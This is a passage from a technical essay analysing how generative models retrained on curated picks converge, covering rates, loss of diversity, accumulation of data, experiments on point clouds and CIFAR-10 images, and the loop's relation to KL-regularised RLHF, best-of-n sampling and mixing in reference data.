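| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 99.0% | 1.0% | 0.0000001% | 0.010 |
| 5 | 40.0% | 60.0% | 0.0009% | 0.240 |
| 10 | 0.4% | 99.3% | 0.2% | 0.007 |
| 16 | 0.0006% | 52.9% | 47.1% | 0.249 |
| 25 | under 0.0001% | 0.01% | 99.99% | 0.0001 |

Low reward variance in a single round isn't evidence that the loop has converged. After 10 rounds the variance is lower than at the start, but six rounds later nearly half of the outputs belong to a type that originally made up one in a billion.

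### What happens to diversity

Variance collapse here means that the rewards become equal. The outputs themselves can stay very different.

Ferbach and colleagues illustrate this with points in a plane that form several round clusters. The reward is constant and highest inside four separate discs, and falls with distance outside them. In the predicted limit, only the points inside the discs remain, in their original proportions. The variance of the reward is then zero, but the points are still spread across four distant regions.

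Likewise, if a curator liked a thousand pictures equally and more than any others, the final model would still produce all thousand, although sampling errors can make it lose some of them.

This protection covers only exact ties. Suppose one picture's reward is 0.01 below another's. A curator choosing between the two would pick the worse one 49.75% of the time, which would look like indifference in almost any experiment. But with unlimited K, each round multiplies the worse picture's odds against the better one by e^(−0.01). Those odds halve about every 69 rounds, so the worse picture disappears in the limit.

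## How fast does it converge, and do trained models follow?

The convergence theorem describes the limit of infinitely many rounds and gives no rate. No single rate could hold for every loop, because the maximisers can be arbitrarily rare at the start and other outputs can have rewards arbitrarily close to theirs. If we fix the maximisers' initial probability and the gap between their reward and the rewards of other outputs, the update formula determines the speed. The rates derived here follow from that formula, though Ferbach and colleagues don't state them.

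### A clear winner

Suppose every output other than the maximisers has a reward at least g below the maximum. Late in the loop, nearly all candidates are maximisers. A runner-up whose reward is exactly g lower then competes against K − 1 maximisers and wins with probability 1/(1 + (K − 1)e^g). Its selection weight is K times that:

long-run factor = K / ( 1 + (K − 1) e^g )

In the long run, each round multiplies the remaining probability, 1 − mₜ, by about this factor. For g = 1, the factor is 0.54 with two candidates, 0.44 with four, and 0.37 (e^(−1)) with an unlimited number. The divergence KL(p∞‖pₜ) = log(1/mₜ) is almost equal to 1 − mₜ once 1 − mₜ is small, so it shrinks at the same geometric rate.

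The early rounds are slower. In the two-output example with K = 2, a round multiplies the bad output's share by

1 − p tanh(g/2)

where p is the good output's share. With g = 1 this is 0.95 when p is 10%, and it approaches 0.54 only as p approaches one.

When the gap g is small, the long-run factor is roughly 1 − g(K − 1)/K. The loop therefore converges half as fast when the curator chooses between two candidates as it does with an unlimited pool, and three quarters as fast when the curator chooses among four. In the earlier example of a picture 0.01 below the best, the halving time rises from 69 rounds with unlimited K to 138 with K = 2.

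Wei and colleagues prove that the loop converges geometrically in a harder setting, where the curator's taste drifts towards whatever the model produces. Their result applies only if the model's outputs and the curator's taste both start close to a single winner. When the taste is fixed, their bound on the odds between two outputs guarantees geometric decay from any starting point, though the loop actually converges faster than the bound implies.

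### When the best outputs start out rare

The long-run factor doesn't tell us how long the maximisers take to become common. Since no selection weight reaches K, a share that starts at m is below K^t m after t rounds. The maximisers therefore need at least

log(1/m) / log K

rounds to take over. For m = one in a million, that is about ten rounds with K = 4 and twenty with K = 2, however strongly the curator prefers them.

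A perfect curator nearly achieves this. Always picking the best of K candidates for t rounds is equivalent to picking the best of K^t outputs from the first model, so the share of outputs that are not maximisers falls to (1 − m)^(K^t). With K = 4 and a starting share m of one in a million, maximisers make up 65% of outputs after ten rounds and 98.5% after eleven.

Convergence takes longer when the curator is noisier. The table compares the minimum number of rounds with the number needed when all other outputs have a reward exactly 1 below the maximum.

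| Candidates per contest | Minimum for any rewards | Rounds to pass 50% (gap of 1) | Rounds to pass 99% (gap of 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| K = 2 | 20 | 36 | 45 |
| K = 4 | 10 | 22 | 28 |
| Unlimited K | 1 | 14 | 19 |

Most of the rounds are needed to make the good output common. With K = 4, its share of outputs takes 22 rounds to grow from one in a million to a majority, and only six more to reach 99%.

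### No gap below the maximum

Many rewards have no gap. If the reward is a smooth function of an image, small changes to the best image give images that score almost as well, so curation can barely separate them.

The Gaussian case shows what happens then. Let the first model's outputs be points in d dimensions that follow a standard normal distribution, and let the reward be

r(x) = −‖x‖² / 2

where ‖x‖ is the distance from the origin. The best output is the origin itself, with reward 0. With unlimited K, t rounds multiply the starting density by e^(t r(x)), apart from rescaling. The starting density is proportional to e^(−‖x‖²/2), so the result is proportional to

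e^( −(1 + t) ‖x‖² / 2 )

This is again a normal distribution, now with variance 1/(1 + t) in each direction. The average of ‖x‖² is d/(1 + t), and its variance is 2d/(1 + t)². It follows that

expected shortfall from the maximum = d / ( 2(1 + t) )

variance of the reward = d / ( 2(1 + t)² )

For large t these are close to d/(2t) and d/(2t²). Starting the model off-centre, changing its initial width or making the reward steeper affects the early rounds but not these leading terms.

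Convergence is now much slower. In one dimension, the shortfall starts at 0.5 and reaches 0.05 after nine rounds and 0.005 after 99. At a geometric rate, the second tenfold reduction would take about as many rounds as the first. Convergence is even slower in more dimensions, because the curator has to correct the output in every direction at once.

The outputs also bunch together here, and their standard deviation falls like 1/√t. The collapse of reward variance reduces diversity in this case because only one point has the highest reward.

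In general, the speed depends on how much probability the first model puts near the maximum reward. If the probability of a reward within ε of the maximum is proportional to ε^a for small ε, then with unlimited K the shortfall shrinks like a/t and the reward variance like a/t². The Gaussian case has a = d/2. Rewards spread evenly between 0 and 10 have a = 1, so after 100 rounds the average reward is about 0.01 below the maximum.

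With finite K, the surviving outputs eventually have nearly equal rewards, so the factor (K − 1)/K from the small-gap case applies again. Choosing between two candidates (K = 2) therefore doubles the long-run shortfall compared with infinite K, to d/t in the Gaussian case.

In an intermediate case, the maximisers have positive probability but other rewards come arbitrarily close to the maximum. The theorem then guarantees convergence in KL divergence, but the rate needn't be geometric. If the rewards just below the maximum have a positive, finite density, 1 − mₜ falls only like 1/t.

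### Adding picks to the old data

So far, each round's picks have replaced the previous round's. If developers instead keep everything, the pool starts with one batch from the first model, each round adds an equally large batch of picks, and the next model trains on the whole pool.

Before round t + 1 the pool contains t + 1 batches, and its overall distribution is pₜ, because the current model fits the pool exactly. The new batch has distribution pₜH. Averaging the t + 2 batches gives

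pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) [ 1 + (H(x) − 1) / (t + 2) ]

Curation pushes in the same direction as before, but each new batch is a smaller part of the pool, so its effect shrinks like 1/t. Let ρ be the long-run factor from the case with a clear winner. Once the maximisers dominate, each round multiplies the remaining probability by about 1 − (1 − ρ)/(t + 2). The logarithms of these factors add up to about −(1 − ρ) log t, so

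remaining probability ≈ constant × t^(−(1 − ρ))

The maximisers' odds against the rest therefore grow like a power of t, whereas they would grow exponentially if new data replaced the old. For a gap of 1, the exponent is 0.46 with K = 2 and 0.63 with unlimited K. The exponent cannot exceed 1, however large the gap, because the original batch stays in the pool and its share falls only like 1/t.

Convergence is much slower with accumulation than with replacement. If the good output starts at 10%, with K = 2 and g = 1, replacement takes it past half in six rounds and to 92% in ten. Accumulation takes it to only 21% in ten rounds, and needs nearly 200 to pass half and roughly 40,000 to reach 92%. In the Gaussian case with unlimited K, the shortfall shrinks like d/(2 log t) with accumulation, instead of d/(2t) with replacement.

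Ferbach and colleagues suggest that accumulating data would stabilise the loop and avoid the collapse of reward variance, but leave this for future work. The formula supports the claim about stability but not the one about collapse. The sum of 1/t over all rounds is infinite, so worse outputs still disappear in the limit and the reward variance still goes to zero. Accumulation only delays the collapse, though perhaps beyond any number of rounds that matters.

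Without curation, the formula leaves the model unchanged, and Ferbach and colleagues prove a more general version of this for fixed weights on the earlier batches. The uncurated experiments on accumulation therefore concern only sampling and training errors. *Collapse or Thrive* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of using data across model generations, on two statistical estimation tasks and on language-model fine-tuning. It concluded that careful handling of the available data can contain model collapse. This conclusion doesn't carry over to the effect of selection.

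The power law also depends on batches being the same size. If the pool doubles every round, the new picks are always half of it, and the remaining probability shrinks geometrically again. For K = 2 and g = 1, it shrinks by a long-run factor of 0.77 each round, compared with 0.54 under replacement. So whether accumulation protects variety on the web depends on how fast the amount of curated material grows.

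### Experiments on points in a plane

Ferbach and colleagues tested the loop on trained models, using a program as the curator that computes a known reward and picks by Luce's rule. These experiments therefore test the retraining dynamics, not whether people choose this way.

The simplest runs use points in a plane and a small diffusion model, which generates points by removing noise step by step. In each round, the model produces 10,000 points, the curator picks one point from each pair, and a new model trains from scratch on the 5,000 winners.

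In one run, the original data formed eight round clusters. The reward was highest, and constant, within distance 1 of one cluster's centre, and fell by 10 for every unit of distance beyond that. After eight rounds (five in the preprint by Ferbach and colleagues), only that cluster remained.

That is about what the theory predicts. If the curator always prefers points from the favoured cluster, that cluster's share grows from 12.5% to 66% in three rounds and 98.6% in five. Convergence inside the cluster is slower because the reward has no gap at the edge of the disc.

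A second run used "two moons", a standard test dataset of two interlocking crescents. The reward was proportional to a classifier's probability that a point belonged to one of the crescents. After five rounds of curation, essentially only that crescent remained.

Ferbach and colleagues also trained a diffusion model on the example with four equally good discs. Over four rounds, the points gathered in all four discs and the variance of the reward collapsed, as the theorem predicts. This run is the most informative of the three because it distinguishes the theorem's prediction from a collapse onto a single place.

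### Experiments on images

The larger experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten equally common classes, such as airplanes, cats and trucks. The first model was trained on the collection's 50,000 training images. It was a flow-matching model, an image generator that learns to transform random noise into pictures. Each round, the model generated 50,000 images and the curator kept 2,500. The rewards came from VGG11, an image classifier that labels 92.39% of test images correctly.

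Neither the main text nor the appendix gives K for these runs, and Ferbach and colleagues didn't release their code. If every generated image entered exactly one contest, K was 20, but the paper doesn't say that it did.

Each round fine-tuned the previous model because training a new one from scratch takes 20 hours on one high-end graphics processor. A round used a million training images, counting repeats. With a dataset of only 2,500 picks, each image was used about 400 times, whereas the theory assumes unlimited data.

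In the first image experiment, the reward was five times the classifier's probability that the image showed an airplane. Over ten rounds, the average reward rose steadily and the model collapsed to the airplane class. The paper plots the class shares but doesn't give the final numbers.

The theory also predicts how fast this should happen, but the paper doesn't check that prediction. Suppose airplanes start at 10% and the classifier is always right and certain, so the reward gap is 5. With K = 20, airplanes would make up about 82% of outputs after one round. With K = 2, they would reach 96% after five. Ferbach and colleagues report that the airplane share reached its maximum at the end of the loop, which suggests that the trained model moved more slowly than either prediction. Fine-tuning may not have fully matched the distribution of selected images, and many generated images probably got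 middling scores from the classifier. Without knowing K, one can't tell how much each contributed.

In the second experiment, the reward was 15 times the classifier's confidence, meaning its probability for the most likely class, whichever class that was. Over 20 rounds the average confidence rose, as expected, but the class shares also became increasingly unequal. They stayed roughly balanced in a companion run that mixed in real images. Ferbach and colleagues ran the version with only curated data three times and found little variation between runs, but again they only plotted the class shares.

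The imbalance arises because the classifier recognises some classes more confidently than others. With a multiplier of 15, a difference of 0.05 in confidence is a reward difference of 0.75. If K is large, that roughly doubles the odds of the higher-reward image relative to the other every round. A curator who selects only for recognisability can therefore unintentionally remove whole classes.

Image quality didn't clearly suffer. The Fréchet inception distance, a standard measure of how far a collection of generated images is from the real collection, rose sharply in both experiments, but Ferbach and colleagues attribute most of the rise to the imbalance between classes. Precision, which measures how many generated images look like real ones, increased in both.

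These runs are good evidence for the direction of the effect. Real networks, trained imperfectly on finite data, moved towards the outputs the curator preferred, and the average reward rose. But the runs started from easy conditions. The favoured cluster held an eighth of the original points and airplanes were a tenth of the training images, so the curator had plenty of good candidates from the first round. A model whose best outputs are one in a million would be a much harder test, because a batch of 50,000 images would contain such an output only about 5% of the time.

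The image runs also stopped far short of the theorem's limit. For the airplane reward, that limit contains only the images with the highest airplane probability among those the first model could generate. An image that the classifier scores at 0.999 has a reward 0.045 higher than one it scores at 0.99. Even with unlimited K, the odds of generating the first rather than the second take about 15 rounds to double. A ten-round experiment can therefore show the other nine classes disappearing but very little of the selection among airplanes.

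## In what sense is the loop the same as KL-regularised RLHF?

Ferbach and colleagues state that t rounds of curation, with unlimited candidates per contest and no reference data, produce exactly the model that is optimal for KL-regularised RLHF with β = 1/t. With a finite number of candidates, the match is only approximate. The match also covers only the ideal outcome of each procedure, not how developers train the model.

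### The ideal RLHF model

RLHF looks for the model p that maximises

E_p[r] − β KL(p‖p₀)

where E_p is the average over outputs of p. To find it, take the exponential tilt of the starting model,

q(x) = p₀(x) e^(r(x)/β) / Z, where Z = E₀[e^(r/β)]

Taking logarithms gives r(x) = β log( q(x)/p₀(x) ) + β log Z. If we substitute this for r in the objective, p₀ cancels:

E_p[r] − β KL(p‖p₀) = β log Z − β KL(p‖q)

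The first term on the right doesn't depend on p, and the KL divergence is zero only at p = q, so q is the only solution. The argument requires Z to be finite, which it is if the reward has an upper bound.

The tilt q also has the highest average reward of any model whose KL divergence from p₀ is no greater than its own. A model at least as close to p₀ as q with a higher average reward would score higher than q on the RLHF objective, which is impossible because q maximises that objective. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) starts from this problem of maximising average reward within a given KL divergence from p₀.

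### Why t rounds give β = 1/t

As K grows without limit, a round of curation multiplies each output's probability by e^r and rescales. After t rounds the factors have multiplied to e^(tr), so

pₜ(x) = p₀(x) e^(t r(x)) / E₀[e^(tr)]

This is the RLHF solution with 1/β = t.

In the two-output example, the rewards are 1 and 0 and the good output starts at 10%. Three rounds multiply its odds of 1/9 by e³, giving 2.23, or a share of 69.1%. RLHF with β = 1/3 should produce the same share. Its objective is 0.356 at 69.1%, compared with 0.100 for the starting model and 0.232 for a model that always produces the good output. Setting the derivative to zero confirms that the objective is highest at 69.1%.

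The formula β = 1/t assumes that the curator follows Luce's rule and chooses in proportion to e^r. If the curator chooses in proportion to e^(τr), as in Wei and colleagues' version, then β = 1/(τt). Doubling τ, which makes the curator more decisive, has the same effect as doubling the number of rounds.

The convergence theorem corresponds to the case where β goes to zero. If β were exactly zero, all models that produce only maximisers would score equally under the RLHF objective. As β approaches zero, the tilted distribution keeps the maximisers in their original proportions, so it approaches p∞, the same limit as the loop.

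### The anchor moves

The equivalence also applies to a single round, with the current model in place of p₀. Each round therefore solves

maximise E_p[r] − KL(p‖pₜ)

Each round of the loop is a KL-regularised RLHF problem with β = 1 and the current model as the reference. The next round keeps the same β but uses the updated model as the reference, so nothing penalises drift from the original model.

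The two-output example shows how the total restraint weakens:

| Round | Share of the good output | KL from the previous model | KL from the first model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 23.2% | 0.073 | 0.073 |
| 2 | 45.1% | 0.115 | 0.408 |
| 3 | 69.1% | 0.117 | 1.004 |

The KL divergences of the three steps add up to only 0.306, but the final model's divergence from the first model is 1.004. KL divergences along a path don't add up to the divergence between its ends. Here the difference equals the sum, over the rounds, of how much the average reward rose from that round to the last.

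If the anchor stayed at p₀ with β = 1, the third model would score below the starting model, because its average reward is 0.691 and its penalty would be 1.004. A developer could keep the anchor fixed by always drawing the candidates from p₀. Every round would then give the same result, 23.2%.

In the ordinary loop, the number of rounds determines the equivalent value of β. Stopping after ten rounds gives the ideal RLHF model for β = 0.1, and running more rounds corresponds to a smaller β, and so to a weaker KL penalty. An RLHF developer chooses β before training, but when the loop runs through pictures that people post on the web, there may be nobody deciding when to stop it.

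### With finite K, the match is approximate

The two-output example can't reveal a mismatch in shape, because every share between 10% and 100% is the RLHF solution for some β. It does show how much weaker selection is with few candidates. The table gives the β that matches each share:

| Rounds | K = 2 | K = 4 | Unlimited K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.53 | 1.51 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
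| 3 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.33 |

With three outputs, there is generally no matching β. Suppose the model produces outputs with rewards 0, 1 and 2 equally often, and the curator chooses between two candidates. Averaging over the possible rivals gives selection weights of 0.592, 1 and 1.408. The curator therefore multiplies the odds of the middle output against the worst by 1.69, but the odds of the best against the middle by only 1.41. A tilt would multiply both odds by the same factor, because the reward gaps are equal.

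To see how far the K = 2 round is from an RLHF solution, we can still compare it with RLHF at β = 2.38, which gives the same average reward, 1.27.

| Reward | Start | One round, K = 2 | RLHF, β = 2.38 | RLHF, β = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 33.3% | 19.7% | 20.7% | 9.0% |
| 1 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 31.5% | 24.5% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 66.5% |

The K = 2 round moves the model to a KL divergence of 0.0571 from its starting point, while RLHF reaches the same average reward at 0.0563. The curated model therefore moves further than necessary for that reward, but in this case by less than 2%.

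A round with finite K does solve an RLHF problem exactly if we change the reward. Since p_next = pH = p e^(log H), the round maximises

E_q[log H] − KL(q‖p)

over models q. The effective reward is log H, which ranks outputs in the same order as r but can't exceed log K. It also depends on the current model. For K = 2, H(x) is twice the chance that x beats a random output of that model, so the effective reward of an output falls as its competition improves.

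### Finite K always restrains the loop more

Phan and colleagues proved that a single round with finite K never moves the model further, in KL divergence from the current model, than the β = 1 tilt does. In the three-output example, the divergence is 0.057 for the round and 0.266 for the tilt. The proof requires only that the tilt's divergence be finite, so the reward can be unbounded.

For bounded rewards, the covariance argument used earlier for the average reward extends this to any number of rounds. After t rounds with finite K, φ(x) = log(pₜ(x)/p₀(x)) is the sum of log H(x) over the rounds, so it rises with the reward. The difference t r(x) − φ(x) also rises with the reward, because in each round H(x)/e^{r(x)} is the average of K/(e^{r(x)} + S), which falls as r(x) rises.

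Now move gradually from the curated model to the RLHF solution, through models proportional to

p₀(x) e^( φ(x) + s (t r(x) − φ(x)) )

with s going from 0 to 1. The rate at which the KL divergence from p₀ changes is the covariance of the whole exponent with t r − φ. Both rise with the reward, so the covariance can't be negative and the divergence never falls along the way. The average reward never falls either, since its rate of change is the covariance of r with t r − φ.

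So after t rounds with any finite K, the loop has moved no further from p₀ than RLHF with β = 1/t, and its average reward is no higher.

Phan and colleagues also give a way to bound one round's movement without knowing the model's probabilities. For each contest, compute the curator's selection probabilities λ₁, …, λ_K and then

λ₁ log(Kλ₁) + … + λ_K log(Kλ_K)

For four pictures with rewards 2, 1, 1 and 0, this is 0.22. The average over contests is an upper bound on the KL divergence from the old model to the new one. It can't exceed the divergence of the β = 1 tilt by more than log 2, or about 0.69. A numerical search suggests that the true limit is nearer 0.15. Someone running the loop could use this bound to monitor it, but only if they know the rewards.

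### How quickly the gap closes

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* shows that the KL divergence from the tilt to the actual next model is at most log(1 + V/K), where V = Var(e^r)/E[e^r]². The divergence therefore shrinks at least as fast as 1/K.

The paper also claims a matching lower bound, that total variation distance can't shrink faster than 1/√K. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any set of outputs. The claim contradicts an older theorem on importance sampling, which estimates averages under one distribution from weighted samples of another. *Importance Sampling* (Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues, 2015) showed that for any quantity between −1 and 1, the bias of the weighted average is at most 12(1 + V)/K.

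Luce's rule uses the same weights. The expected weighted average over K candidates is therefore the average over the curator's picks, and the bias is the difference between the curated model and the tilt. The largest such difference is twice the total variation distance, so

total variation distance ≤ 6(1 + V)/K

For large K, this rules out a lower bound of order 1/√K. In the first round of the two-output example, the distance is 0.054 for K = 4 and 0.024 for K = 10. As K grows, the distance approaches 0.26/K and the KL divergence approaches 0.19/K².

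The number of candidates needed, K, depends on how far the tilt is from the current model. Agapiou and colleagues recommend keeping (1 + V)/K small, and note that 1 + V is at least e^KL, where KL is the divergence of the tilt from the current model. K therefore has to grow at least exponentially with this divergence.

Moving the anchor helps here because it splits one long step into several short ones. Suppose we want the good output to reach 69.1%, as in the β = 1/3 model, using K = 4 candidates. Tripling the rewards and running one round raises 1 + V to 4.9, which is more than K, and the good output reaches only 30.4%. Three ordinary rounds, each with 1 + V below 1.3, bring it to 46.3%, which is much closer but still well short of the target.

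Four candidates can be even less adequate when outputs are long. If a text consists of many independent parts that each add a similar amount to the reward, 1 + V is the product of the values for the parts, so it grows exponentially with length. This doesn't happen if the total reward stays within a fixed range.

### Always choosing the best candidate

Hard best-of-n sampling corresponds to a perfect curator with K = n. It moves the model by a KL divergence of at most log n − 1 + 1/n, but this bound doesn't establish whether the model moves in the same direction as it would under RLHF.

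The loop is usually not the same as KL-regularised RLHF, because hard selection uses only the ranking of the candidates, whereas RLHF also uses the sizes of the reward differences. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* gives an example with three outputs whose probabilities are 0.75, 0.2 and 0.05 and whose rewards are 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Choosing the better of two candidates raises the average reward from 0.086 to 0.145, at a KL divergence of 0.084. RLHF would reach 0.174 at the same divergence. Hard selection gains less because much of the probability it shifts goes to the middle output, which is barely better than the worst one.

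Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, determined exactly when the two agree, assuming that ties between rewards have probability zero. Let F(l) be the share of the first model's outputs with reward at most l. The best of n candidates is x if x is drawn and the other n − 1 candidates score lower, so hard selection multiplies the density at x by n F(r(x))^(n−1). RLHF multiplies it by e^(r(x)/β)/Z. For these to be equal, log F must be a linear function of the reward:

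F(l) = e^( (l − b) / ((n − 1)β) ) for l ≤ b

Here b is the highest reward. In other words, the shortfall b − r must follow an exponential distribution with mean (n − 1)β.

If the mean shortfall is 1, then n = 1 + 1/β. In this special case, t rounds of Luce's rule with unlimited candidates produce the same model as a single hard selection of the best of t + 1 candidates.

Repeated hard selection weakens the KL penalty much faster. Since t rounds of best-of-n are equivalent to one round of best-of-n^t, the matching β is 1/(n^t − 1). With four candidates, β is 1/3, 1/15 and 1/63 after the first three rounds, compared with 1, 1/2 and 1/3 for the noisy curator with an unlimited pool. The slower 1/t decline therefore comes from the curator's noise.

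Balasundaram and Rameshwar also show that hard selection and RLHF become similar for long texts. They model the text as a Markov chain, in which each new state depends only on the one before, and assume that the reward is a sum over neighbouring states. If the number of candidates grows as e^(mδ), where m is the length and δ is the allowed KL divergence per step, the divergence between the two results, divided by m, goes to zero as m increases. The total divergence could still grow, but more slowly than the length. Human curators also couldn't realistically compare that many candidates, since a length of 100 and δ = 0.1 would require about 22,000.

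### Reward-weighted regression

Reward-weighted regression is an older reinforcement learning method that comes closest to the loop. The current model tries out actions, and the next model is trained on them by maximum likelihood, with each action weighted by the reward that followed. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, showed that with exact training one iteration is

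p_next(a) = p(a) Q(a) / V

Q(a) is the expected total reward after action a, and V here is the average of Q under the current model (unrelated to the V in the sampling bounds above). The rewards must be positive.

If the task has a single step, Q is the reward of the output. Using e^r as that reward gives p_next = p e^r / E[e^r], which is the same update as a round of curation with unlimited K. Reward-weighted regression keeps every sample and weights its contribution, while the loop discards some samples so that good outputs become more frequent in the training data.

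Štrupl and colleagues proved that the method converges to an optimal policy, even in tasks with many steps. Applied to the loop with unlimited K, their theorem covers the case where the best outputs have probability zero under the first model, which Ferbach and colleagues' KL result excludes. If the possible outputs form a closed, bounded set and the first model has a continuous density that's positive everywhere, the probability of any neighbourhood of the best outputs goes to one. If several outputs tie for best, the way that probability is divided among them may keep changing.

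Their rates also match those derived earlier for the loop. Convergence is geometric with finitely many states and actions, and can be slower when actions form a continuum.

They warn against transforming rewards with a nonlinear function such as the exponential, because this can change which policy is optimal. Exponential weighting can favour a gamble over a safe action with a higher average reward, because a higher average of e^r doesn't always mean a higher average of r. This isn't a problem for the basic loop, because each output has one fixed reward and the exponential preserves the order of the rewards.

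### Distilling the best of n

Best-of-n sampling takes a lot of compute because it generates n answers to return one. Best-of-n distillation avoids this by training a model to produce such answers in one attempt. Aminian and colleagues mention several methods of this kind, including BOND, which Sessa and colleagues introduced in 2024. They also note that Meta further fine-tuned its language model Llama 2 on best-of-n outputs. This fine-tuning is a round of the curated loop in which a reward model acts as a nearly perfect curator.

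Repeating the distillation, each time starting from the new model and matching its best-of-n distribution exactly, gives the same result as repeated hard selection. This converges to the same p∞ as the noisy loop if the maximisers have positive probability and ties are broken at random. Real distillation methods only approximate the best-of-n distribution, so it doesn't follow from the exact case that they converge.

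### What the trainer doesn't see

The equivalence means that two optimisation problems have the same solution. RLHF training and the loop can still differ in the intermediate models they pass through, the amount of data they need and the errors they make. RLHF usually trains towards its target in a single process with a fixed anchor, whereas the loop needs t rounds of generation, selection and training. Training errors in one round also become part of the next round's anchor.

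The two trainers also have different information. An RLHF trainer has a reward function and can measure the divergence from p₀, so it can balance reward against divergence. The trainer in the loop can't determine from the winners alone how strongly the curator preferred each one, or which β the model has reached.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of winners and losers, relative to a fixed reference model, without fitting a separate reward function. With unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model, its solution is again the reference model tilted by e^(r/β). In the two-output example, DPO with β = 1 would therefore raise the good output's probability from 10% to 23.2%, using comparisons between only two candidates. The loop raises it to only 14.2% from the same comparisons, because it trains on the winners and discards the losers.

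Zhao and colleagues call their version of the loop "DPO-like" and say it isn't strictly an instance of DPO. When K = 2, the loop uses the same Bradley-Terry model of choice as DPO, but its training objective is different. Zhao and colleagues compare the fixed reference model in DPO to reference data in the loop, but adding reference data changes the KL objective, so β = 1/t holds only for the purely curated loop.

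## What changes when reference data is mixed in every round?

With a reference share α above zero, the loop no longer converges to the maximisers alone. The update is

pₜ₊₁(x) = α p_ref(x) + (1 − α) pₜ(x) H(x)

and the curated term is never negative, so after the first round every output keeps at least α times its reference probability. If photographs make up a fifth of each training set and 10% of them show cats, at least 2% of the model's outputs will show cats, however much the curator dislikes them.

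This floor limits how far the model can move from the reference data, measured in one direction. The ratio p_ref(x)/pₜ(x) never exceeds 1/α, so

KL(p_ref‖pₜ) ≤ log(1/α) for every t ≥ 1

The bound on KL(p_ref‖pₜ) is 0.69 when half the data is reference data and 2.30 when a tenth is. It holds for every K, reward and first model. RLHF penalises the opposite divergence, KL(pₜ‖p_ref), which is harder to control.

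### Higher reward, limited drift

Ferbach and colleagues proved two bounds for a mixed loop that starts at the reference distribution. As before, let u(x) = e^r(x), and let M be its highest value. The first bound is that in every later round the average of u exceeds its starting value by at least

α² (1 − α) × ((K − 1)/K) × Var_ref(u) / M

The reference data pull the average reward back towards its starting value, but they also keep the rewards varied, so the curator always has samples with different rewards to choose between.

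The factor α² turns out to be unnecessary. The proof uses the fact that the variance of u never falls below α² Var_ref(u), but a mixture with a share α of reference data has at least α times the reference variance. Let G be ((K − 1)/K) Var_ref(u)/M, and let Dₜ be the excess after t rounds. Earlier we saw that curation raises the average of u by at least ((K − 1)/K) Varₜ(u)/M. In the first round this is G, so D₁ ≥ (1 − α)G. In later rounds it is at least αG, so if Dₜ ≥ (1 − α)G, then

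Dₜ₊₁ ≥ (1 − α)(Dₜ + αG) ≥ (1 − α)G

In the two-output example (rewards 1 and 0, good output at 10%) with K = 2 and α = 0.5, this raises the guaranteed excess from 0.006 to 0.024. The actual excess is 0.036 after one round and 0.108 in the limit.

The average of r itself can't fall below its starting value either. The ratio pₜ/p_ref starts at one everywhere. Each round multiplies it by (1 − α)H, which rises with the reward, and then adds the constant α, so after every round the ratio rises with the reward. By the earlier covariance argument, the average of any increasing function of the reward therefore stays at or above its reference value.

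The second bound concerns KL(pₜ‖p_ref). If the curated share 1 − α is below 1/K, then

KL(pₜ‖p_ref) ≤ log( α / (1 − (1 − α)K) )

The proof uses only the fact that H is below K. Suppose no output is more than B times as common as in the reference data. After another round, that factor is at most α + (1 − α)KB. This bound equals B when B = α/(1 − (1 − α)K), so in a loop that starts at p_ref, no output ever becomes more than that many times as common as in the reference data.

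This condition requires a lot of reference data, more than 50% with two candidates and more than 75% with four. The bound can also be very loose. For K = 2 and α = 0.75 it is 0.405, while the divergence in the two-output example never exceeds about 0.001.

Two refinements follow from results in earlier sections. If the rewards span a limited range R, the tighter cap on H relaxes the condition to

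α > ((K − 1)/K) (1 − e^(−R))

For R = 1, that is 32% with two candidates, 47% with four and 63% with an unlimited number. If the maximisers have reference probability m > 0, the divergence is at most log(1/m) for every α and K. This is because the ratio pₜ/p_ref is highest for the maximisers, and their total share can't exceed one, so the ratio is at most 1/m. The divergence can grow without limit only when the maximisers have zero reference probability.

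Neither of Ferbach and colleagues' bounds shows that the mixed loop converges. A model could satisfy both and still change forever.

### Convergence when most of the data is reference data

Zhao and colleagues proved that the loop converges when α > (K − 1)/K, the same condition as in the KL bound. The loop then approaches the same limit at a geometric rate from any first model.

Their proof considers two models at total variation distance d. One can draw a candidate from each model in such a way that the two candidates are identical with probability 1 − d. Drawing K such pairs, all of them match with probability at least 1 − Kd, and a curator facing identical sets can make identical choices. So the distributions of the picks are at most Kd apart. The reference data are the same for both models, so after training the distance is at most

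K(1 − α) d

If K(1 − α) is below one, every round brings any two models closer together, and Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees a single limit. With K = 2 and α = 0.75, the distance to the limit at least halves every round.

The limit depends on the reference data, the reference share and the curator, but not on the first model. Any output absent from the reference data therefore disappears, even if it is the curator's favourite. A loop started at p_ref would never produce it, and a loop started from any other model converges to the same limit.

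For finite K there is no explicit formula for the limit, and Zhao and colleagues leave open what happens when α is at or below (K − 1)/K. The two-output case shows that this threshold is sufficient but not necessary. Let q be the good output's share of the reference data, s its current share, and g the reward gap. For K = 2, one round gives

s_next = αq + (1 − α) [ s + s(1 − s) tanh(g/2) ]

The right-hand side is an increasing, concave function of s. It is above s at s = 0, because αq is positive, and below s at s = 1, because q is less than one. It therefore equals s at exactly one point. Since the function is increasing, the loop moves towards that point from either side without overshooting, so it converges for every positive α.

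With q = 10%, g = 1 and α = 0.5, the limit is 16.3%. These values are exactly at the threshold, which Zhao and colleagues' theorem excludes. When there are only two outputs, the same argument works for any K because the curator's chance of picking a good candidate is an increasing, concave function of the number of good candidates.

The factor K can't be improved for a single round without limiting the rewards. If one model never produces a certain excellent output and another produces it once in a million times, a curator who overwhelmingly prefers that output makes it almost K times as common in the second model, so the two models move apart. This growth slows once the output is common, but a one-round bound can't reflect this slowdown.

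### An explicit limit for unlimited K

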